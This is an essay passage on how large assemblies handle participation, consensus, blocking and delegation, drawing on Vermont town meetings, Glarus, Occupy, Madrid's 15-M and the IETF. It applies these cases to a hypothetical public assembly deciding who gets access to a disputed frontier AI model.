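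The share of people who speak falls as attendance grows. In Bryan's table *Correlates of Talk Democracy*, the number of people present accounts for about 56 percent of the variation in this share between meetings. Adding the length of the meeting raises the figure to about 70 percent. Bryan found no relationship between how full the hall was and how much people talked. People speak less at night meetings, mainly because those meetings are more than an hour shorter. Organisers of a seven o'clock assembly could therefore probably hear from more people by starting earlier, but probably not by booking a smaller room.

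Researchers at the University of Vermont counted again in 2019. These six towns come from the top and bottom of the ranking in the university's *Real Democracy Scores* and *Town Meeting Project 2019 Town Data Overview*, so they exaggerate the contrast.

| Town | Population | Present at peak | Spoke | Share who spoke | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belvidere | 412 | 31 | 25 | 81% | 4 hours |
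| Fayston | 1,298 | 85 | 41 | 48% | 3 hours |
| Charlotte | 3,818 | 119 | 48 | 40% | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| Georgia | 4,691 | 115 | 25 | 22% | 1 hour 32 minutes |
| Randolph | 4,715 | 123 | 21 | 17% | 3 hours |
| Williston | 9,341 | 87 | 5 | 6% | 30 minutes |

Charlotte and Randolph held meetings of about the same size and length, yet more than twice as many people spoke in Charlotte. Size limits participation, and the agenda and the town's habits presumably determine how close a meeting comes to that limit.

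Majority rule helps these meetings keep moving. At a 1992 meeting of 96 people, the town of Newark debated whether to open its roads to snowmobiles. Thirteen people spoke in 14 minutes. The meeting then voted to end the debate, and voted against opening the roads. An assembly run by consensus can't cut off discussion this way while somebody still has a serious objection, and a larger crowd is more likely to include such a person.

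According to Vermont Public's *As attendance declines, communities search for ways to boost town meeting* (2015), however, attendance at Vermont town meetings had fallen to 11 percent of registered voters after decades of decline. The University of Vermont's *10 Years of Vermont Town Meeting Day Turnout* adds ten more years of data and shows the share of people voting in person still falling. An assembly that could only advise a developer would give people less reason to attend than a town meeting, which sets residents' taxes.

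### The Landsgemeinde in Glarus

Thousands of voters attend the Landsgemeinde, an open-air assembly held in the Swiss canton of Glarus since at least 1387. Only one other canton still holds one, according to *People's Assemblies in Switzerland and their contribution to direct democracy* (Roca, 2026). On the first Sunday in May, voters decide the canton's laws, taxes and spending in one sitting. Any citizen aged 16 or over may take the stage without notice and propose a change to any item.

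Nobody officially counts attendance, because the presiding official normally estimates the majority by looking at the raised hands. Researchers long put attendance at about a quarter of the 26,000 voters, but Schaub and Leuzinger (2018), in *Die Beteiligung an der Glarner Landsgemeinde ist tiefer als vermutet*, used photographs of the square to estimate only about 10 percent, or some 2,600 people. *O sister, where art thou?* (Gerber, Schaub and Mueller, 2019) reports that 20 to 35 people usually speak in a year, which is about one in a hundred of those attending.

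The assembly gets through its agenda in three to five hours because most of the work happens beforehand. The cantonal parliament drafts the proposals, and about three weeks before the meeting every household with a voter receives a booklet of around 100 pages explaining them. At the meeting, a proposal passes without a vote if nobody speaks against it. *When the people speak* (Gerber and Mueller, 2018) found that 57 percent of the 189 proposals between 2000 and 2012 passed this way. If somebody does object, a few people speak for and against, and a majority decides by show of hands. Swissinfo reports that in one recent year half a dozen people spoke on a plan for car-free days beside a lake, and after some negotiation the assembly settled on three Sundays.

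Gerber and Mueller also coded all 492 speeches from those years for how well the speakers justified what they wanted. Politicians gave 59 percent of the speeches and generally argued better. But when an ordinary citizen gave an excellent speech against a proposal, the estimated chance of changing or defeating it rose from around 10 percent to over 30 percent. This advantage disappeared if a politician answered with an equally good speech. Excellent speeches by citizens were rare, so the estimates are very uncertain, but they give some reason to think a large crowd can listen to an argument and act on it.

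More than 90 percent of proposals nevertheless pass as parliament wants, and fewer than 2 percent fail outright, according to DeFacto's *Landsgemeindedemokratie jenseits von Stolz und Vorurteil* (2023). This is probably partly because the crowd defers to whoever wrote the proposal, and partly because parliament avoids drafting anything the crowd would reject. In Glarus, voters elect the people who draft the proposals. If a developer drafted the proposal for an assembly on its own model, and silence counted as consent, the developer would have the same advantage without facing an election.

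### How Occupy shared out the time

Occupy Wall Street drew crowds of a similar size on its busiest evenings, with no parliament to prepare the agenda and no microphone. Brecher's estimate implies that the people's mic stretches a two-minute speech to between four and six minutes. At that rate, if facilitators spend the first half-hour of a three-hour meeting explaining the rules, the assembly has time for 25 to 37 speakers. An amplified meeting of the same length with no introduction would have time for 90.

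The method also had advantages. The chapter excerpted in Nonprofit Quarterly describes the assembly as clumsy for detailed questions but very effective at binding people together and establishing broad principles. It is hard to imagine the method working for a test result. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration came with a range and several conditions, which a speaker calling it out a few words at a time would be tempted to omit. But this is the easiest of Occupy's problems to solve, since an assembly on AI could hire a hall with loudspeakers.

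The speakers' list determined who got the few turns available. Its keeper could move under-heard groups up the list, which changed the mix of speakers without lengthening the meeting. Facilitators also asked people from more privileged groups to "step back" and leave room for others. If 100 people want to speak and there is time for 30, the list keeper decides which 70 don't get a turn.

A speakers' list can only reorder the people who have asked to speak. In Glarus, about one speaker in five was a woman. Gerber and her colleagues surveyed some 800 residents and found that the gender gap in attendance was mostly among older people, and that differences in political interest, knowledge and confidence largely explained it. The gap in speaking existed at every age, and those differences did not explain it. The survey was online and not fully representative, but it suggests that many people will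 sit in a large meeting for hours without asking to speak. A group of five is probably a better way to hear from them.

A list keeper also has to judge people quickly, mostly by appearance, which works moderately well for sex and race. But on a question about access to an AI model, the assembly might most need to hear from the people who run a small hospital's computers, and the list keeper can't identify them by sight.

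Facilitators rotated so that no one would gain lasting control. Organisers trained them beforehand and paired new ones with experienced ones. The facilitators gave only their first names. The chapter admires this effort not to look like leaders but calls it "sometimes less than convincing", because holding the attention of a huge crowd under unfamiliar rules took charisma and eloquence. The role could therefore rotate only among people with those skills.

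### Hidden leaders

Jo Freeman explained this difficulty in the early 1970s in *The Tyranny of Structurelessness*, an essay about the American women's movement, in which many groups had rejected formal leaders and rules. Freeman argued that every group soon develops a structure, because people differ in talent, background and free time, and some are already friends. The friends talk between meetings, trust one another's judgement and arrive with their minds largely made up. They become an elite without anyone planning it. Since the group officially has no leaders, nobody can say what power they hold or vote them out.

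The same thing happens in public, where journalists who want somebody to quote pick a spokesperson the group never chose and cannot replace. Freeman recommended that groups give named people specific tasks, hold them answerable to the group, rotate the jobs, and spread information and resources widely. She did not want a return to conventional hierarchy, and she accepted that a group could work without formal structure if it was small and similar in outlook, had one clear task, communicated closely and needed little specialised skill. An open assembly on a frontier model would meet at most one of those conditions, the clear task.

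The anarchist feminist Cathy Levine replied in *The Tyranny of Tyranny* that small groups of friends were a strength of the movement. She argued that large formal organisations wear people out and reproduce the way of life the movement wanted to escape, and that women needed room to develop their own ways of working. This is a reasonable defence of small groups that act for themselves, but it does not apply to a meeting of several hundred people, mostly strangers, who have to live with what a minority of friends arrange.

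Later activists responded more practically by adopting much of what Freeman had asked for, and the assembly in Zuccotti Park had plenty of formal structure. But its weak point was the work done outside the assembly. People at the afternoon facilitation meeting judged which proposals were ready, and most of those who came to the evening assembly had not seen how they decided.

The example of Glarus suggests that formal structure does not get rid of leaders either. Politicians there give most of the speeches and speak last on disputed items, and the head of the government judges close votes with no appeal. But everyone in the square knows who these people are, and voters can remove them. That fits Freeman's argument, since her main complaint was that hidden leaders answer to nobody.

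In an assembly on AI, the most likely hidden leaders are the few people who can understand a system card. Others would turn to them during breaks, and their view of what the tests mean would spread before the meeting had discussed it. If the assembly gave them an official role and made their names, employers and written answers available to everybody, other members could see where a view had come from and ask someone else, though the people in that role would be no less influential.

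### When a discussion becomes an audience

People stop having a real conversation somewhere between five and ten participants, if the plagiarism experiment is a fair guide. A facilitator can keep something like a discussion going in larger groups, up to the point where people can no longer answer each other. Suppose each person needs three two-minute turns, to make a point, respond to an objection and say whether the answer satisfied them. A three-hour meeting on one question then has room for 30 people. This is close to Graeber's observation that groups of more than 20 or 30 now rarely attempt consensus without a fallback vote. It also fits Belvidere, where 25 of 31 people spoke in four hours.

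A meeting of 90 people allows each person one statement and no replies. In Vermont, most people usually say nothing once attendance passes about 100, and in Glarus about 99 percent only listen. For most participants, then, a meeting stops being a discussion at about 30 people, and by roughly 100 they are only listening.

Listening can still be useful, as the Glarus speeches suggest. A thousand people could hear 30 good speeches on who should have access to a disputed model, and many might change their minds. But a hospital technician with an awkward objection is more likely to raise it among five people than in front of a thousand. Small groups would therefore have to meet first, on another day, and send their points to the large meeting in writing or through delegates. If the large meeting then declares a consensus, nobody will have stopped the proposal, but silence will be the only evidence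 that at least nine in ten of those present agree.

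## Testing for consensus and handling blocks

At the end of a discussion, the facilitator asks whether anybody blocks the proposal. What happens after a "yes" depends on the decision rule, and the rules in common use give objectors very different amounts of power. In a meeting of 100 people who all vote, they work like this:

| Rule | Effect of one block | Objectors needed to stop a proposal |
|---|---|---|
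| Full consensus | The proposal fails | 1 |
| Modified consensus, 90 percent | The meeting votes | 11 |
| Modified consensus, four fifths | The meeting votes | 21 |
| Modified consensus, two thirds | The meeting votes | 34 |
| Rough consensus | The meeting has to answer the objection | No fixed number |

### Two thirds or nine tenths

Graeber put the fallback vote at Occupy Wall Street at two thirds, and Brecher put it at roughly nine tenths. Both were probably right about the periods they described. *First General Assembly of New York Established* (2011), a participant's report from the day after the first meeting, lists a two-thirds vote after a block among a procedure committee's ideas. The participant heard this second-hand, but the report matches Graeber's recollection and predates it by eighteen months.

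By 27 September, ten days into the occupation, the threshold had changed to 90 percent. According to the blog post *"Occupy Wall Street" comes the Boston* (2011), a man who had been to the New York camp told Occupy Boston's first assembly about modified consensus, and Boston copied New York's 90 percent threshold. Occupy Fargo-Moorhead's *General Assembly 4 Minutes* (2011) also associate the "Occupy Wall Street Model" with 90 percent on 16 October. A later text from the movement's website, which Crooks and Liars (2013) republished, gives the same figure. The two-thirds threshold therefore seems to have applied to the August planning meetings, and the 90 percent threshold to the camp from late September at the latest.

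The choice of threshold can decide the outcome. The Stranger's *Three Hours with Occupy Seattle's General Assembly* describes the Seattle assembly, whose fallback was a four-fifths vote, considering whether to move its camp to a college. A majority was in favour, but somebody blocked, and the second vote was 89 to 24, or 79 percent. The proposal failed, and the assembly spent more than three hours without making a decision. The proposal would have passed if two opponents had changed sides, and would have passed easily under New York's August rule.

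Boston's first assembly, with about 600 people, clearly favoured occupying a square soon, but a few blockers held out over the date. The group reached modified consensus only at its third assembly. Occupy Boston's *General Assembly*, a page on the group's wiki, later called "consensus" a bit of a misnomer for a process that included votes.

### The chance that nobody blocks

Suppose each person at a meeting independently blocks a proposal with probability *p*. Each person lets it through with probability 1 − *p*, so all *n* people let it through with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Under a fallback vote, the proposal passes if fewer than a fixed share of the meeting opposes it. The table gives the chance that a proposal passes. In the last three rows, each person independently opposes it with the probability shown.

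| Rule and level of opposition | 12 people | 100 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full consensus, 1% would block | 89% | 37% | 0.004% |
| Full consensus, 5% would block | 54% | 0.6% | almost 0 |
| 90 percent rule, 5% opposed | 88% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 90 percent rule, 12% opposed | 57% | 33% | 3% |
| Two-thirds rule, 30% opposed | 72% | 78% | 99% |

Under full consensus, each additional person increases the chance of a block. A meeting of 1,000 has at least an even chance of agreement only if no more than about one in 1,440 people in the population it draws from would block. Under a 90 percent rule, a meeting of twelve can fail because two opponents happen to attend, but in a large meeting the share of opponents is likely to be close to their share of the population. As the meeting grows, approval therefore becomes more certain if 5 percent of the population is opposed, and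 failure becomes more certain if 12 percent is opposed.

People at a real meeting persuade one another, so their decisions are not independent. The facilitator also reworks the proposal to win over the people who dislike it. Both should lower *p* as the meeting goes on. Nobody carried a block through during Brecher's two days at the park. If each of 300 people had a 1 percent chance of blocking, even a single proposal would pass only about 5 percent of the time. Discussion or social pressure must have kept the chance of blocking well below that level.

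Opinions also cluster. Suppose that half of all meetings contain no potential blockers, and that in the other half each person has a 2 percent chance of blocking. The average is still 1 percent, but a meeting of 1,000 now reaches full consensus about half the time. The formula is therefore too pessimistic about proposals that hardly anyone minds. Shyness can also make consensus more likely than the formula predicts. If doubling the size of a meeting halves each person's chance of blocking, so that the average number of blockers stays at one, the chance of full consensus is roughly 37 percent whether 100 people attend or 10,000. A large meeting may therefore reach full consensus because people who objected did not dare to block.

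Organised opponents can block a decision by packing the meeting. If 150 people support it, blocking it takes 76 opponents under a two-thirds rule, but only 17 under a 90 percent rule. The higher threshold that Occupy adopted for its camp protected minorities better than the August rule did, but it also made decisions easier to sabotage.

### Experiments on unanimity

The arithmetic leaves out how a voting rule affects the discussion before the vote, which psychologists and economists have studied in small groups. For *Inside the Jury* (1983), Reid Hastie, Steven Penrod and Nancy Pennington showed a filmed re-enactment of a murder trial to 69 mock juries of twelve people. Juries that had to be unanimous deliberated for about 138 minutes on average, compared with 103 for those that needed ten votes and 75 for those that needed eight.

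The verdicts were much the same. But juries that did not need a unanimous verdict were more likely to vote early and then argue for their positions, and members of small minorities took less part. Juries that had to be unanimous spent more of their time going through the evidence. The extra hour therefore seems to have improved the discussion more than it changed the result, at least in this one case, where nobody's freedom was at stake.

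Requiring unanimity can also make people hide what they know. In a 2000 paper, Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey reported an experiment in which they secretly chose one of two jars of coloured balls, and each player drew a ball that matched the chosen jar 70 percent of the time. The group then voted on which jar it was. One answer, "guilty", needed every vote, and anything less counted as "innocent".

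In a group of three that must be unanimous to convict, the vote of a player who has drawn an innocent ball makes a difference only if both of the others vote guilty. If they are voting honestly, they have both drawn guilty balls, and two guilty balls against one innocent ball make guilt 70 percent likely, so she should vote guilty despite her own evidence. Players in this position did so between a third and a half of the time. In theory, unanimity should therefore have produced more wrongful convictions than majority rule, but the groups in the experiment made fewer.

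A person at an assembly who privately doubts a model's safeguards may keep quiet because everybody else seems satisfied. If several people do this, their agreement rests on less evidence than it appears to.

Discussion before voting largely solves the problem, according to an experiment that Jacob Goeree and Leeat Yariv published in 2011. They gave groups of nine a similar task under simple majority, two-thirds and unanimity rules, and let some groups exchange messages first. The three rules produced clearly different decisions in groups that could not exchange messages. When players could, they mostly told one another what colour ball they had drawn, the groups decided better, and the differences between the rules shrank, even when the players' interests conflicted. This is encouraging for assemblies, but few people could explain why they distrust a safety test as briefly as a player could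 report the colour of a ball.

Christopher Karpowitz, Tali Mendelberg and Lee Shaker (2012) studied who speaks by forming 94 groups of five with different numbers of women and asking them to choose a principle for sharing out income. Under majority rule, women in the minority spoke much less than their share. The gap disappeared under unanimity, which gives a group a reason to listen to the few women it has to win over. In groups with many women, however, majority rule served them better, since women who are the majority already have the votes.

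None of these experiments had more than twelve people in a group. They give good reasons for requiring unanimity in small groups, where it is also easier to reach because fewer people can block a decision. They provide almost no evidence about an open meeting of several hundred, where most people will not speak under any rule.

### The picket line

A block during the planning of Occupy Wall Street shows how much depends on the facilitator's response. At the assembly's meeting in Tompkins Square Park on 13 August 2011, somebody proposed an action with striking Verizon workers.

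Justine Tunney, an early Occupy organiser, later used the story to argue against consensus because it had let one person's whim overrule everybody else, in a passage that Graeber quotes. By her account, about a hundred people loved the idea of joining the picket line until a woman who was busy tweeting casually blocked it. The facilitator asked why, the woman said that solidarity with workers would put off right-wing supporters, and the discussion stopped.

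Graeber was also there and found the block exasperating at the time, but he remembered about sixty people and a different ending. The facilitator asked whether anyone else shared the objection, and to her surprise, probably a little under a third of the meeting did. Some of them were anarchists who did not want to tie the new movement to established unions so early. She then asked whether anybody felt strongly that the assembly should vote, and no one insisted.

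A third witness, the journalist Nathan Schneider, supports parts of Graeber's version. In *Some Assembly Required* (2012), he counted "sixty or so" people, with Graeber as one of the two facilitators. According to Schneider, the proposal was to hold a meeting on the picket line, and the blocker, Alexa O'Brien, did not want the assembly to lose its independence. She said it needed to appeal to the right as well as the left, and a graduate student behind Schneider muttered in disbelief. Schneider mentions neither the larger group of objectors nor the offer of a vote, so his account cannot settle those points, on which Graeber and Tunney disagree. Both were writing about eighteen months later to win an argument over consensus.

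Even on Graeber's account, the proposal probably had enough votes to pass. It needed 40 of the 60 votes under the two-thirds rule, and if slightly fewer than 20 people objected, about 41 were left. The objectors prevailed because nobody asked for the vote. Under the later nine-tenths rule, seven objectors could have defeated the proposal in a vote. A fallback vote protects the majority only if somebody calls for it, and people who have just spent hours seeking agreement may find that rude.

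Graeber came to think the assembly had been right not to force the matter. The people in the park had not committed to anything, and he thought many of the objectors would have stayed away from a meeting on the picket line. Without them, he argued, the assembly might later have appointed marshals and police liaisons for the first day of the occupation, which could have ruined it. Nobody can check this, but it shows that he thought the purpose of the block was to keep people from leaving.

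### Leaving the Puerta del Sol

The 15-M assembly in Madrid used full consensus with more than a thousand people in the square. For *Délibérer au sein d'un mouvement social* (2012), the sociologist Héloïse Nez followed about sixty of the movement's assemblies and working groups over nine months. On 28 May 2011, she watched the assembly at the Puerta del Sol discuss a minute's silence for protesters whom the police had injured in Barcelona. An older man said people had been silent for far too long and proposed a minute of noise. The facilitator suggested a minute of silence followed by a minute of noise, and many people raised their hands. Then someone proposed the opposite order. The assembly could not agree on the order and decided nothing.

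The next night, at about midnight, one person blocked the date of the following assembly because they lived outside the city and worked on weekdays, and the meeting ended without a date. That same assembly began requiring objectors to give reasons and help look for a solution, and it let people draw circles in front of their faces to show doubt without blocking. Some neighbourhood assemblies went further and counted 80 percent support as consensus.

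The hardest question was whether to take down the camp, which the assembly was already debating on 29 May. WL Central's *#Acampadasol ends and #Spanishrevolution prepares for the Post-camping Era* (2011) reports that a four-hour assembly in early June decided to leave on 12 June. The reasons included hygiene and security in the camp, but the main one was a wish to move the movement's work into the neighbourhoods.

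Marzolf and Ganuza (2016), in *¿Enemigos o colegas?*, write that the movement left the square by consensus. But a participant whom Nez heard a month later said that many people in the camp had not wanted to leave, and that the assembly had decided by "majority consensus", not unanimity. Nez borrows the French scholar Philippe Urfalino's idea of "apparent consensus", which reconciles the two accounts. In such a consensus, the reluctant minority stops resisting the decision without agreeing with it.

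In Madrid, the minority also had an alternative. The assembly acknowledged that individuals might continue the occupation by themselves, and some did. WL Central's *Camps in Madrid and Barcelona dismount* (2011) reports that they argued the plan had always been to remain indefinitely, and that the others respected their choice. The decision to leave was therefore closer to permission than an order, which must have made it much easier to accept.

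A similar move worked for an Occupy group in a small American town. An anarchist who took part recalls in CrimethInc.'s *Democracy versus Autonomy* (2016) that about a hundred people were arguing over whether to set up a camp without a permit. The facilitator asked who wanted to sleep there that night, counted about seven hands, and told the meeting to split into those who would and those who would not. Ten minutes later, 24 people were on the campers' side. Splitting up could not settle the group's mission statement, since the group could have only one, and it gave up on writing it after weeks of daily meetings because one person kept blocking it.

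On 3 July, a commission at the Puerta del Sol proposed replacing consensus with discussion followed by a four-fifths vote, with every reasoned objection entered in the minutes. Most of the roughly 500 people present were in favour, but about twenty crossed their fists against it. These opponents, about 4 percent of the assembly, could block the change under consensus, though they would have been far too few to do so under the proposed rule. A young woman asked whether they were going to decide by consensus to stop deciding by consensus. After more than two hours, they agreed only to think about it more, and the assembly was still using consensus the following February. A group that adopts full consensus may therefore be unable to abandon it, so an assembly on AI would have to choose its fallback at the start.

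Nez concludes that the consensus rule did some good because, together with regulated speaking turns, it kept parties and unions from taking over. She also saw twelve activists in the Vallecas district quickly settle a dispute about whether to talk to local politicians. In the square, however, the long debates about procedure wore people out, and those with the least political experience were the most likely to give up. She suggests that majority voting might have included them better. An experiment by Karpowitz and colleagues found instead that unanimity helps people who are less heard, but it measured who spoke in a single session, while Nez measured who came back.

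### Rough consensus among internet engineers

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the technical standards that computers use to communicate. Like a general assembly, it is open to anyone and has no formal members, so it would be hard to decide who could vote. It has worked for decades by rough consensus. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) describes this as agreement that a chair may declare once the group has properly dealt with every objection, even if some people still object.

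A chair tests for consensus by asking whether anybody cannot live with format A. Asking whether everyone is happy with it would lead people to list complaints, most of which they can live with. The narrower question lets the group concentrate on the reasons behind the remaining objections. The group may accept an objection and change the design, or it may conclude that the flaw is real but not worth fixing. In that case, the chair has to explain the decision to the objector, who can appeal.

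Sometimes the chair asks people to hum for or against an option. Humming gives a rough sense of the room without letting anyone count heads, and the chair uses it to decide which objections to take up first. Resnick gives two examples to show why numbers do not settle the matter:

- A hundred people approve a protocol, and a few point out that it will congest the network and has no way to slow down. Nobody answers them. There is no consensus, because the group has ignored a serious problem.
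- Five of six experts choose a well-tested algorithm and answer the sixth, who prefers his own. He gets a hundred people, mostly colleagues who have never taken part, to write in on his side. The chair asks each of them for new information and gets no reply. The chair may then declare rough consensus for the five.

The second example deals with packed meetings. The 17 or 76 people who could wreck a vote would achieve nothing here unless they had an argument that the meeting had not yet answered. Resnick also warns against false agreement. People may give up because they are tired, or two sides may agree to drop their objections to each other's bad ideas. In either case, the chair should still make the group deal with the unresolved problem.

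The method has a drawback that horizontalists would notice at once, which is that an IETF chair, unlike an Occupy facilitator, judges whether an answer to an objection is good enough. The chair is more like a Quaker clerk, and Resnick credits a book on Quaker decision-making with inspiring some of his thinking. The IETF also doesn't always work as he describes. He wrote his description partly because working groups had begun to treat hums as votes and to let majorities win without considering minority concerns.

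Rough consensus also depends on objections being answerable. At an assembly on access to a disputed model, one person might object that the list of trusted defenders leaves out small hospitals, and the meeting can add them. Another might say that copies of the model will leak, and security specialists can reply with evidence that others can examine. But if a third says that no private company should own such a tool, the chair cannot find a technical error in that objection, and declaring it "answered" would mean ruling against it.

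An assembly on AI could still borrow much of the method. It could use a chair with no tie to the developer, require written reasons for every dismissed objection, and send appeals to someone other than the chair. It could then decide objections about facts by how well they had been answered. For objections about values, it would be more honest to hold a vote and publish the numbers alongside the objectors' reasons, as the losing proposal in Madrid would have required.

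### Objectors who cannot leave

Graeber's defence of the block depends on members being able to leave. His rule of thumb is that in a group with no agreed principles, people should block only if they would otherwise leave. *The General Assembly* (Writers for the 99%, 2011) describes the same test in Zuccotti Park, where facilitators warned that a block meant the objector would go if the group did not address the concern. The test makes sense in a camp, because a group that ignores a block loses someone's work and company. A member who leaves also gives something up, which discourages frivolous blocks, and no longer takes part in the action they objected to.

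An objector to a frontier model cannot leave in this sense. He can walk out of the meeting, but if the model later helps somebody attack his power company, he will lose electricity too. The developer loses nothing when he goes. He also gives up very little by threatening to leave, since most people at an open assembly may never have planned to attend another. Graeber thought O'Brien's block was irresponsible for much the same reason, because she would not really have left.

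Withholding a model, like releasing it, affects people who cannot escape the decision. For example, a hospital's IT staff who want to use the model to find security flaws before criminals do cannot opt out of the risk they face without it. People who cannot escape a decision arguably need a veto more than people who can, but if everyone exposed to harm has one, some will block the release and others will block the delay, even though one of the two has to happen.

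Graeber's Common Dreams essay gives another justification for blocking, comparing the blocker to a high court that strikes down a law for violating basic principles. This justification does not depend on participants being able to leave. But a court applies a constitution, and Graeber concedes that the August assembly had no agreed principles. An assembly on AI could first write some, for instance that no release may rely on secret evidence alone, and allow blocks only on those grounds. Someone would then have to judge whether a block qualified, which would restore the role of chair.

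He also argues that activist groups that give up consensus eventually give up direct democracy too, and says he knows of no exception. Some of Madrid's neighbourhood assemblies are at least partial exceptions, because they accepted decisions with 80 percent support from their first meeting and remained open to everyone.

A more modest version of his defence still holds. Graeber describes a meeting of about 200 people in London at which the facilitator held a vote on joining a march. Because the vote bound nobody, Graeber considers it a poll, and he sees nothing wrong with polls. An advisory assembly on a model also binds nobody. A block there cannot stop a release, but it can stop the assembly from announcing that everyone agreed. Objectors can fairly ask for that much, and the assembly can keep its recommendation while reporting how many people objected and why.

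### When nobody agrees

If the developer has promised to follow the assembly's decision, a block can stop a release only if the default, meaning what happens without consensus, is to withhold the model. If each of 1,000 people independently has a 1 percent chance of blocking, full consensus fails 99.996 percent of the time, so whoever chose the default has in effect made the decision.

The default also affects which agreements an assembly reaches. In a simple example, everyone must agree on an option on a scale from 0, where nobody gets the model, to 10, where everyone does. Each person prefers whichever option is closer to his or her ideal. The most cautious person's ideal is 2, the most eager person's is 8, and the others' are somewhere between.

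| If the meeting fails to agree | Outcomes everyone would accept instead |
|---|---|
| Nobody gets the model (0) | Anything up to 4 |
| Everyone gets the model (10) | Anything from 6 upwards |
| Trusted defenders get it (5) | None |
| Another body picks 0 or 10, and both seem equally likely | Anything from 3 to 7 |

When the default is 0, the cautious person, who wants 2, will accept nothing higher than 4, because 4 is as far from what she wants as the default is. When the default is 10, the eager person, who wants 8, will accept nothing lower than 6 for the same reason. The same people with the same opinions will therefore end up on different sides of the middle depending on a rule that someone made before they arrived.

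If the default is access for trusted defenders, the assembly will not be able to agree on any change to it. Widening access makes the cautious person worse off and narrowing it makes the eager person worse off, so one of them will always block. This default still looks like a fair compromise, and in an emergency it may well be the safest one. A hold that expires after 30 days does not help the assembly agree either if the model is then released to everyone, because the eager person only has to wait.

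The last row resembles what happens after a hung jury, when the prosecution may bring the case again before different jurors. Neither side gets its way by refusing to agree. On the scale above, both the cautious and the eager person expect to end up an average of 5 points from their ideal, and each will compromise substantially to avoid that risk. A general assembly could get a similar effect by sending deadlocked questions to a citizens' assembly, chosen by lottery, that decides by majority vote. This works only while the result is hard to predict. If polls showed that most people wanted the model held back, the cautious side would have good reason to block and wait for the citizens' assembly to decide.

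## Linking many meetings through delegates

A public square holds a few thousand people at most, and nearly all of them only listen. To let more people take part without electing anyone to decide for them, some movements have met in small groups and sent one delegate from each to a joint meeting. This could in principle let a million people discuss a question such as who should have access to a disputed model. Whether it works depends mostly on what the delegates are allowed to agree to.

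### Spokes, delegates and representatives

In a spokescouncil, every group chooses a spokesperson, or "spoke", and everybody meets in one room. The spokes sit in a circle with their groups behind them, like the spokes of a wheel. Suppose the circle is discussing a proposal to give a disputed model only to approved defenders, and one spoke represents a group of hospital technicians. She turns round and asks her group, which will support the proposal if small hospitals can get approval without hiring a lawyer. She tells the circle, another spoke suggests one application for all the hospitals in a region, and she turns round to ask her group again. Once the wording stops changing, the facilitator asks each spoke for their group's answer.

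A mandated delegate goes to a meeting elsewhere with instructions her group has agreed on. If the meeting proposes something her instructions don't cover, she has to bring it back to her group for discussion before she can agree to it. The group can replace her at any time. An elected representative, by contrast, may agree to whatever he thinks best and usually answers for it only at the next election.

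Edmund Burke made the classic case against binding mandates in 1774, in a speech to the Bristol voters who had just elected him to the British parliament. He told them that he owed them his judgement as well as his effort. He argued that under binding instructions, the decision comes before the debate and is made by people hundreds of miles from those who hear the arguments. Many constitutions also reject binding mandates, and under France's, any such mandate on a member of parliament is void.

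Burke's objection applies to decisions about a frontier model, since a delegate who has questioned the testers for two days knows more about the tests than the people who sent her. But those people know more about running a hospital, and she may forget that if she is free to ignore them. A spokescouncil partly avoids the problem because the groups hear the debate themselves, though this works only while everyone fits in one room.

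### A million people in groups of sixteen

When there are too many delegates to meet in one room, they have to choose delegates of their own. If about a million people meet in groups of 16, and each group sends one person to a group of 16 at the next level, five levels are enough to end with a single group.

| Level | Groups | People meeting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (local) | 65,536 | 1,048,576 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 65,536 |
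| 3 | 256 | 4,096 |
| 4 | 16 | 256 |
| 5 (top) | 1 | 16 |

With one meeting a day, a proposal that starts in the local groups reaches the top on the fifth day. The answer takes four more days to come back down, so one round takes nine days. Three rounds of amendment take 27 days, or 25 if the local groups start each new round the same evening they hear the result of the previous one.

No other group size is clearly better. Groups of 100 would need only three levels and 15 days for three rounds, but most people say nothing in a meeting of 100. Students in the plagiarism experiment still replied to one another in groups of five, but groups that small would need nine levels and 51 days.

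The workload is uneven. Someone who stays in a local group attends six meetings in the 27 days, while someone who reaches the top level attends one every day. A nurse on night shifts might manage six, but the upper levels would tend to fill with people who have time to spare. Groups could send a different delegate each time, but each new delegate would have missed the previous discussion.

Detail also gets lost on the way up. If each group passes on its three most important points, the local groups produce nearly 200,000 points and the top meeting receives 48. Many of the 200,000 will be duplicates, so the loss is smaller than these totals suggest. Points that only a few people could have made are most at risk. If a technician's warning has an 80 percent chance of being passed on at each of the four handovers, it has about a 41 percent chance of reaching the top meeting.

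Voting can distort the result further if each group decides by majority and its delegate reports only the winning side. Nine people can outvote the other seven in a group of 16, delegates from nine such groups can outvote the other seven at the next level, and so on. In the extreme case, 59,049 people in the right groups, less than 6 percent of the total, could win at the top against everyone else. Assigning people to groups at random would make this nearly impossible, and delegates can prevent it by reporting how their groups divided.

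If 1 percent of people would block a proposal and are spread evenly, about 15 percent of the local groups contain at least one of them, so full consensus among 65,536 groups is practically impossible. If a group blocks only when most of its members want to, scattered blockers almost never succeed. Sixteen hospital technicians could still block a proposal under this rule if they met as one group, but not if they were spread across sixteen groups. The way organisers divide people into groups therefore influences which objections count.

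### Occupy's Spokes Council

Occupy Wall Street tried a spokescouncil because its general assembly could no longer keep up with the camp. By 19 October 2011 there were 54 working groups, and an eyewitness report, Granny Peace Brigade's *Spokes Council Proposal for Occupy Wall Street* (2011), described the assembly as "bursting at the seams". The Structure Working Group's *OWS Structure Proposal* (2011) reported that many of the groups that did the daily work had stopped coming regularly. It also said that attendance changed so much from night to night that the assembly had trouble making consistent decisions, and that nobody had to account for how groups spent the money the assembly gave them.

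The working group proposed that a Spokes Council meet on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays to handle logistics and budgets. The general assembly would meet on the other four evenings and keep control of declarations, relations with the wider movement and the money that concerned the movement as a whole. It could also dissolve the council with a week's notice.

The rules were supposed to stop spokes from becoming leaders. Spokes could not decide anything themselves and had to report disagreements within their group, and each group changed its spoke at every meeting. Only a whole group could block a proposal. If consensus failed, the council would vote, and opposition from a tenth of it would defeat the proposal. If all 54 groups had joined, six could have done this. Caucuses, groups of people who shared an experience of being marginalised, could also delay a proposal until the next meeting while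 they discussed whether it might harm them.

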